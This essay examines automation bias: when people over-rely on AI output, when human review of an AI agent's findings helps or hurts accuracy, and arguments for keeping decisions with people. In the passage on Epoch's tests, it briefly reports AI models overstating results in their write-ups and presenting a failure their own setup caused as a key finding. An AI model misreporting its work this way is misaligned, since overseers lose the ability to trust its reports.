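# Human judgement in AI-assisted work and the drift toward automation bias

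## The division of labour and what automation bias means

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists named it while studying aircraft cockpits, but it is now relevant to much office work. For example, an analyst at a health authority may have to recommend whether to keep funding a follow-up clinic. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps of a task with little or no instruction between them, cleans the patient records, runs the statistical models and drafts the finding that the clinic cut readmissions by 8%. The analyst reads the draft, works out what the figure means for the budget and signs the recommendation.

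Many workplaces, laboratories and laws now assume a division of labour in which AI searches, drafts, computes or recommends, and a person interprets the result and makes the decision. This combines the AI's speed with a decision by someone accountable. But a person's signature looks the same whether they tested the finding against the records or skimmed a fluent summary and agreed with it. The worry is that people will drift, deciding less independently, carefully or competently over time while their formal role stays the same. Opportunities for drift are multiplying. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

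### Fitts and Licklider

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Fitts and his nine co-authors considered people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They considered machines better at acting quickly and with force, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

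Taken literally, the list implies that whatever machines do better should be automated and the rest left to people, so judgement belongs to people only for as long as they are better at it. Fitts and his co-authors acknowledged that the division might change, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had already brought inductive reasoning into computers. Machines can do far more now. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calculator computes without deciding what to compute, whereas a current AI assistant can often complete the whole task correctly.

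The 1951 report also contained warnings that readers of the list tend to miss. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. It predicted that pilots who relied too heavily on the autopilot would lose some skill in manual control, and it recommended giving people active roles to keep them alert. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" made similar worries famous. Sidney Dekker and David Woods later went further and rejected sorting tasks by who does them better, arguing that people's strengths and weaknesses are not fixed and that handing a task to a computer creates new ones, often in ways nobody planned. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation of which tasks end up automated. Even if they are right, the critics' point holds, because correctly predicting which tasks go to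 the machine does not settle how well people will perform the ones they keep.

The analyst's job looks even more like the partnership that Licklider described in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations. Computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for insights and decisions. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, had informal evidence for this from his own work. In 1957 he tried to log his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of speech experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed within seconds.

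Licklider counted those hours as overhead, but they may also be when a person learns which of the six data sets is odd. An analyst who receives the finished chart skips that step. Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and guessed that the interim would last 15 years, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

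### The kinds of mistake

Suppose the agent has merged the records of two clinics with similar names, and the 8% reduction disappears once somebody separates them. An analyst who signs anyway makes a commission error, which means following an incorrect automated recommendation. If instead a quarter's worth of follow-up records is missing and the analyst doesn't notice because the agent didn't flag the gap, the analyst makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

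Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. If one draft in ten contains a serious error and clinics close on the basis of these drafts, an analyst who checks only one in fifty against the underlying data is complacent, even in a month when every draft happens to be right.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call this the "misuse" of automation and say it leads to monitoring failures and decision biases. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right, as when the analyst throws out a sound estimate because it contradicts last year's report. People who worry about automation bias can forget that under-reliance also does harm.

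Warranted deference means following the AI because doing so gives better results than one's own judgement would. If an analyst working alone would be right on 90 findings in 100 and the agent is right on 99, accepting everything the agent reports lets through one error instead of ten. Analysts can improve on that only by correcting more errors than they introduce, and people often fail to do so. Peh and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. So a wrong recommendation that a person approved is not enough to prove bias. One also has to know how good the alternatives were and how much effort checking would have taken.

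### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which those alternatives were unusually clear. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty undergraduates at a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, while the gauges and the map were always accurate.

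The session contained 100 events. On six, the aid failed to prompt a response when it should have, and on another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the averages.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
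| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group rejected all six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed all six. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, all 144 students had the aid, and their error rates were somewhat lower but still substantial. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong recommendations.

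Over the whole session, students with the aid did better than those without it, as the last row of the table shows. Judged by total score, the aid was worth installing. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, which is true of the six silent events. The aid was correct on 88 events in 100, almost exactly the aided group's score. On average, the aided students responded correctly to between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but got about five of its 88 correct prompts wrong, so the human check added less than one correct response in a hundred.

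Blind trust in the aid does not explain this very well. The aided students estimated its reliability at about 82%, but its notifications and directives were correct 94% of the time. They underestimated it, yet still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66 with commission errors), while those who thought it gave bad directives more often tended to make fewer errors. The analysis included only 39 people, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

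Students earning course credit also differ greatly from professionals, but a simulation with pilots, described in Aviation Today, had a similar result. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

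The comparison with the health authority is weaker on one point, because its analyst has nothing like the students' perfect gauges. The students had those gauges on the same screen as the aid, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted them. To check the agent, the analyst has to go back to messy records and make choices about them. Some of these are judgement calls, where the evidence leaves several options equally defensible and values or assumptions must settle the choice. Checking therefore takes more work than glancing at a gauge, and bias is harder to tell apart from sensible trust.

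### Attention as the common cause

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. In the review, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This fits the flight experiment, where the joystick needed constant attention and the aid monitored the gauges. On this account, missing an event and obeying a false prompt can both result from not looking at the gauge. Workload was not enough without an aid that made looking seem unnecessary, since the unaided students had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the same events.

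A rival explanation for commission errors in particular is that people see the contradiction but side with the computer because they think it knows better. Skitka distinguishes this discounting of evidence from a failure to seek it, and the remedies differ. An analyst who never opened the records needs time and a reason to open them, but more time would not change the decision of one who saw the problem and deferred anyway.

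Automation bias also occurs where nothing competes for attention. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to replace a correct first estimate with an incorrect one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 65% from the flight simulator. Skitka and her colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only reversals of correct answers, which leaves out cases where the first estimate was already wrong.

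### What it would mean for the arrangement to be stable

All of these experiments covered a single moment or a few weeks. Stability concerns months and years, and it depends on three things that an employer or a researcher could measure: whether people still form their own views, whether they still catch errors, and whether they keep the skill to do so.

To find out whether the analyst still forms a view, one can ask for an estimate before the agent's draft arrives and see how far it moves afterwards. Psychologists call the result the weight of advice:

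weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An analyst who expects a 2% reduction, reads the agent's estimate of 8% and settles on 5% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the average weight at about 0.3 for outside advice in general, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI that found about 0.54. If the weight climbs towards 1 over a year, the analyst could be drifting into automation bias or rightly deferring to an agent that has improved, and telling which requires knowing whose estimates were right.

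Testing whether people catch errors requires planted mistakes, as in the flight simulator, because the quality of the finished work reveals very little about the person. Peh and colleagues quantify this problem for tests in which candidates may use AI. They call the success rate of someone who only forwards the AI's answer the "AI floor", written c. If a person working with the AI succeeds with probability P, the task reveals only 1 − c/P times as much about that person as it would without the floor. Where the AI alone passes 90% of the time and the analyst with the AI passes 95%, the factor is about 0.05, so the test loses about 95% of its power to distinguish a careful analyst from one who approves whatever the AI produces. A department whose reports stay excellent may therefore not know whether anyone is still reading them critically.

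Skill is simpler to test, at least in principle, by switching the AI off and seeing what the person understands, as Peh and colleagues propose for their own assessments. Repeating the test every few months would distinguish an analyst who has stopped checking from one who no longer can. The difference matters to an employer because more time or a better procedure might restore the checking fairly quickly, while lost skill takes retraining.

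The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one experiment it draws on, 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows people's use of AI over long periods, and they write that this makes it difficult to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide.

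## Reasons for leaving interpretation and decision to people

A health authority that lets an agent clean the records and run the models could also let it decide whether a clinic keeps its funding. There are six main arguments for leaving that decision to people. Three assume that people add something the AI lacks: a sense of what outcomes are worth, knowledge of the situation, or a different pattern of mistakes. These arguments weaken as AI improves, though the one about mistakes only partly. The other three would apply even if the AI were right more often than any person. They concern who has the right to settle questions of value, who is accountable for a decision, and whether human understanding is the aim of the work.

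### Arguments that weaken as AI improves

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. A decision requires both a prediction of what will happen and judgement, which they define as working out how much each outcome is worth. When the price of one thing falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. So if machines cannot supply judgement, cheap prediction makes the people who can supply it more valuable.

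In a made-up example, the clinic has an even chance of being effective. If it is ineffective, keeping it open for another year wastes £400,000 compared with closing it. If it is effective, keeping it open leaves the authority either £200,000 better off or £100,000 worse off than closing it, depending on how much an avoided readmission is worth compared with other uses of the money. Nobody has yet worked out that value, and the two outcomes look equally likely.

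Without a prediction, the authority should close the clinic whatever a readmission is worth, because even at the favourable value, keeping it open has an expected loss of £100,000 (half of £200,000 minus half of £400,000). Judgement about that value is therefore worth nothing. If the AI establishes that the clinic is effective, keeping it open without further thought is worth £50,000 on average. An authority that first works out the value of a readmission, and closes the clinic if the answer is unfavourable, can expect £100,000, so judgement is now worth £50,000.

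Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recognised that a machine shown enough human decisions could learn to predict people's judgements. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot determine who should supply the judgement, and the argument for leaving the decision to people depends on what current AI still does badly.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the output by the standard it expects of employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the two models that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities fell short. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on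 their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such failure from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small an allowance of text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

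*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, also by Epoch, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, their best effort achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Their write-ups overstated the results, so an employer who relied on those alone would have misjudged the work.

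These tests support the argument for now, but may not for long. In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the standard on each.

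Another reason for leaving decisions to people is that they know things the AI does not. An analyst may have heard that the clinic's senior nurse left in March, or that a neighbouring hospital has changed its rules for admitting patients. If a good decision depends on facts like these that never reached the records, the person who knows them should decide. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika say that experts often bring context, tacit knowledge and ethical intuition that AI models cannot. Their example is CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, which could not take in the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use to interpret a scan.

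Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, supports an arrangement close to the analyst's. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research for Australia's national science agency in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. They conclude that automating the gathering and analysis of information tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. For tasks that rely on knowledge experts have never written down, they cite advice to keep a person involved and let the AI collect and summarise information.

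However, the AI lacks much of this context only because nobody has given it access. An agent that can read the authority's email may learn about the nurse before the analyst does. Some knowledge will never be written down, but an agent can ask people for it and still make the decision itself, as a manager can after consulting staff. People may also use their context badly. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment had such context, yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Irons and colleagues found that people have more trouble spotting and correcting an AI's errors as tasks grow more complex, although complexity is one of the usual reasons for keeping a person involved.

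Even a person who knows no more than the AI can be useful by making different mistakes. If an AI and a person each answer the same yes-or-no question, with error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. With independent errors (ρ = 0) they are both wrong on 1% of questions, and on another 18% they disagree, which warns them to look again. With a correlation of 0.5 they are both wrong on 5.5%, with no disagreement to warn anyone. An analyst who reads the agent's draft before forming a view pushes the correlation up, and may remove most of the benefit of having a second judge.

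The benefit also shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate. If its error rate falls to 1% while the analyst's stays at 10%, then in 1,000 independent yes-or-no answers the two disagree 108 times, and the AI is right in 99 of those. If the analyst's answer is used in half of the disagreements, the results will be worse than the AI's alone. This fits a meta-analysis cited in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025). In that analysis, combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Afroogh and colleagues still argue that a person may be worth keeping alongside a more accurate AI, to reduce the chance of rare but very serious errors. That would justify keeping the analyst if the AI's mistakes in the other nine disagreements included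 closing a clinic on which lives depend, and if the analyst could identify those nine mistakes.

### Arguments that hold however accurate the AI is

Even perfect data would leave some questions open, such as whether a patient who comes back after 40 days should count as a readmission, or whether it is better to prevent ten short hospital stays or one long one. Answering them requires a value judgement, and the people who will live with the result have the best claim to make it. An AI is neither a patient nor a taxpayer, so it has no standing to make that judgement for them, however well it forecasts.

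Afroogh and colleagues give everyday examples of people's values outweighing an AI's performance. Parents may want to read bedtime stories to their children themselves. Patients often value the human touch of nurses and doctors even when an AI's diagnoses would be as good or better.

An AI's prediction of what the affected people would choose does not replace their choice, just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. Voting also lets people change their minds and remove officials who ignore them. A harder problem for the argument is that the analyst may not be a patient of the clinic either. The argument therefore supports asking the patients, or leaving the choice to officials whom the public can vote out. An agent that interviewed 5,000 patients and applied their answers would respect their values better than an analyst who guessed. The argument also applies to preparatory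 work, since an agent that cleans the data may have to decide whether 40 days counts.

When a clinic closes, patients can demand reasons, and somebody may have to apologise, reverse the decision or resign. An AI can produce reasons but cannot lose a job or a professional licence. If every serious decision needs someone who can face such consequences, and it is unfair to blame people for what they do not control, a person must control the decision. Irons and colleagues take the fairness point from earlier human-factors work, which holds that it matters most when the stakes are high. Afroogh and colleagues want careful human oversight of every high-risk task, including simple ones such as dispensing medicines. Some laws also require a person to decide.

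Yet people in organisations have long answered for decisions they did not make. A government minister answers for thousands of benefit decisions made by officials the minister has never met. A director could answer for an automated system in the same way, by choosing it, setting its limits and keeping the power to withdraw it. Accountability therefore requires human control at some level, though not necessarily over every case. Requiring a person to sign off each case can even weaken accountability. If an analyst has ten minutes to approve a finding that would take two days to check, the analyst takes the blame for a mistake they had little control over, while whoever set the time limit escapes it.

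In some work, human understanding is itself the aim. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued this about mathematics in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach until a student could learn them from a textbook. If an AI supplies the solution and nobody goes through that process, mathematics gains a true statement and perhaps little else. On this view, people have to keep interpreting results themselves, because no one else can understand the results for them.

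Mathematicians held this view long before AI could prove much. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, a 1982 Fields medallist, who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also calls expanding human understanding the primary goal. Michael Harris co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians about AI.

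In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. It may take many people to interpret what an AI produces, but Nguyen does not think that is necessarily a flaw.

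This does not refute the medallists' premise, because the interpreters are still people, however many are involved. The remaining dispute is whether there will be enough of them with enough time. Work on the classification took decades, whereas the medallists describe solutions arriving faster and faster, often without a proper write-up.

The argument is weaker outside research. Patients need the right decision about their clinic more than they need an analyst who understands it. The medallists do suggest that the argument applies more widely, because in many fields years of training have also taught people to ask new questions. The health authority will want someone who notices, next year, that readmissions are the wrong thing to measure. But in such work understanding is a means to better decisions, and it would be less valuable if an AI learned to ask such questions as well as people do.

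### The division in practice

People divide work in roughly this way when they program with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It classified decisions about the goal, the approach and the test for being finished as planning, and decisions such as which files to edit and which commands to run as execution. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

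What users knew about the problem still mattered. The classifier also rated their apparent expertise at the task, which could be in accounting or law as well as programming. Success was confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic notes that if the advantage of expertise shrank, this would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. It would also be a sign that the arguments from judgement and context were weakening. The ratings are not fully independent of the results, though, because a user whose session goes badly may look less expert in the transcript.

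The 70% figure deserves similar caution. An AI classified the sessions, many of which are too long and complex for people to check its labels reliably. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity and in which people probably make fewer of the decisions. Transcripts also don't show whether a user thought a plan through or copied it from another chatbot. An average over seven months doesn't show whether the users' share is falling.

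In a 2026 pilot covering a wider range of work, Anthropic let three outside research groups study their own questions using data from roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford asked what kinds of work people hand over. It found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. They delegated these tasks most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

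These figures also come from an AI's reading of conversations that the researchers could not see themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that poorly worded questions can produce misleading categories that are hard to catch. Both studies also give better evidence about who sets the direction than about who interprets the output. On interpretation, the lab found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, but varied in how much of it they understood.

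### Whether the human part stays the same

Dekker and Woods, critics of the Fitts list, argued in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Because the work changes, they argued, designers cannot simply subtract the machine's tasks from the list and leave people with the remainder.

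The analyst who no longer cleans the records must instead word the agent's instructions, guess where it might have gone wrong and reconstruct its choices. As with Licklider's data sets, the analyst also misses what the preparation would have taught, such as which clinics keep poor records. This weakens the argument from context, because some of that context came from the work the agent took over. The argument from independent errors is weaker too, because the agent's draft now shapes what the analyst sees. The arguments from values, accountability and understanding still support having particular people decide or understand, but those people may not remain able to do it well.

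Dekker and Woods's argument is conceptual, so it does not establish how large the change is or that it is always for the worse. The research reviewed by Irons and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on what the machine takes over. Automating the gathering of information, and in some cases its analysis, can improve people's understanding of a situation, while automating the decision reduces it. An agent that assembles the readmission figures may therefore help the analyst, but one that also drafts the finding comes close to making the decision.

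Autor and Manyika in effect reply that designers can build tools for collaboration. An automation tool, such as a dishwasher, does the job without the user's expertise, whereas a collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, is useful only to someone who has the expertise to use it. Their main example comes from aviation. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and left startled pilots, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, to control the aircraft. Faced with many warnings, they never worked out what was happening, and the aircraft crashed. A head-up display, by contrast, projects the aircraft's direction, speed and other data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have had fewer tail strikes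 and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than in automatic landings.

Much of the objection holds even if the reply is right, since the autopilot changed what the pilots could do in the way Dekker and Woods would expect. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to make automation a better team player. A head-up display presents data and leaves the flying to the pilot. The equivalent for the health authority's analyst would be an agent that shows the clinic's results under several definitions of readmission and leaves the analyst to write the finding, which takes longer than signing a draft.

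Good design may not be enough either. Autor and Manyika observe that experts use chatbots to test their ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles. They prefer collaboration where full automation is out of reach, not for its own sake. In August 2025 they expected full automation to remain out of reach in many jobs for most of the next decade. Where AI becomes reliable sooner, as it did with Epoch's charts, their argument for keeping a person involved no longer applies, unless the task also raises questions of value, accountability or understanding.

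## What human review adds to or takes from accuracy

An analyst who reviews an agent's findings will fix some errors but also introduce some by changing findings that were correct. If the agent is accurate, there are few errors to fix and many correct findings that the analyst could change by mistake, so even a fairly careful analyst can make the results less accurate.

### The arithmetic of review

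Let p be the share of findings that the AI gets right. The analyst mistakenly overrides a share f of these right findings, and correctly overrides a share d of the wrong ones. A wrong finding that the analyst overrides gets a right replacement with probability r. Assume that overriding a right finding always puts a wrong one in its place. The findings that end up right are then the right ones the analyst left alone plus the wrong ones the analyst repaired:

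joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr

Without review, accuracy would be p. Review therefore helps only if the findings repaired, (1 − p)dr, outnumber the findings spoiled, pf.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. The analyst overrides 3% of its right findings, catches 30% of its wrong ones and repairs 80% of those. Out of 1,000 findings, 950 start out right, and the analyst spoils 28.5 of them on average. Of the 50 wrong ones, the analyst catches 15 and repairs 12. Joint accuracy is 93.35%, so the authority would have had more right findings if the analyst had signed everything unread. At the same catch and repair rates, the analyst would improve on the AI's accuracy only by overriding fewer than about 1.3% of its right findings, or roughly one in 79.

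A better AI makes this harder. In the table, only the AI changes, and the analyst's habits stay the same (f = 0.03, d = 0.30, r = 0.80).

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Highest f at which review does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 96.3% | 0.2% |

The same analyst raises accuracy with the weakest of these AIs and lowers it with the other three. The table may even overstate how well the analyst does in its bottom rows, because a better AI probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so d would fall as p rises.

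Accuracy counts every error equally, but a health authority might consider some errors worse than others. In the example, the analyst introduces 28.5 errors and corrects 12, so review would still be worthwhile if the average error corrected were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the average error introduced. The rare but very serious errors that concern Afroogh and colleagues could meet that condition.

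The formula also shows why a low override rate does not prove automation bias. When an AI is right 95% of the time, an analyst should override only 5% of its findings. An analyst who catches 30% of the errors and never overrides a right finding has an override rate of 1.5% and raises accuracy to 96.2%. An analyst who overrides 1.5% of findings at random lowers accuracy to 93.6%. A manager who suspects rubber-stamping can tell the two apart only by measuring f and d separately, which requires knowing the right answers, for instance by planting errors.

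Telling the analyst to be more suspicious doesn't help much either. Peh and colleagues model checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they flag a problem. An analyst who only flags findings twice as readily, doubling both f and d, corrects 24 findings in 1,000 and spoils 57, so the net loss doubles from 16.5 to 33. The analyst has to get better at telling right findings from wrong ones, usually by looking at evidence that the AI did not use or misinterpreted.

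### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from tasks scored in different ways.

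People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. If performance were all that mattered, the experimenters would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the analyst does.

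One experiment in the review used the same AI accuracy, interface and pool of participants for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. Working alone, people scored 55% on the hotel reviews. With the AI's help they scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI misclassified 27 birds in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors to reach 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer over the AI's, while people who are bad at it have the final say without that knowledge.

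The kind of task also mattered. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, they did 0.19 better. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This may be because creative work contains separate jobs, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision tasks both answered the same question. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance. An analyst who decides whether to sign a finished finding is doing a decision task, even if the finding is ten pages long.

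All these experiments predate current models. The loss seems to have persisted, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself automatically. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. They still did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 across the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. The first review covered mostly traditional AI rather than generative models, so the pattern has outlasted a large change in the technology. However, results vary widely between studies, and the averages don't predict what will happen in a particular office.

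### Chances to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the average is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten studies told participants the right answers during the task.

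When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human and AI together performed about 0.3 better than the better of the two alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the pair performed 0.31 worse. People who cannot check an explanation may simply find it persuasive. However, the uncertainty range for the positive estimate includes zero, and no study varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten studies may be responsible.

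If Berger and colleagues are right, ordinary office work could be a worse setting than their ten studies, because the analyst seldom learns whether last year's finding about a clinic was true, and never within seconds. A less favourable reading of the gains is that the team's score rises because people override the AI less. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to defer to an AI that was better than they were, which was warranted, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

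### Conversation instead of review

Some recent experiments let people converse with a language model instead of giving them a verdict to accept or reject. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. When they worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they did better than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself, which copying its answers could not explain. They seem to have found useful information in its responses and checked it. The result is evidence against any general claim that people only lower accuracy, though GPT-4o is far weaker than today's leading models, so people had more to add.

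Doctors have had less success. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which two more structured ways of working with an AI raised scores from 75% to between 82% and 85%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it.

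In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams assessed whether quantitative social science is reproducible. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

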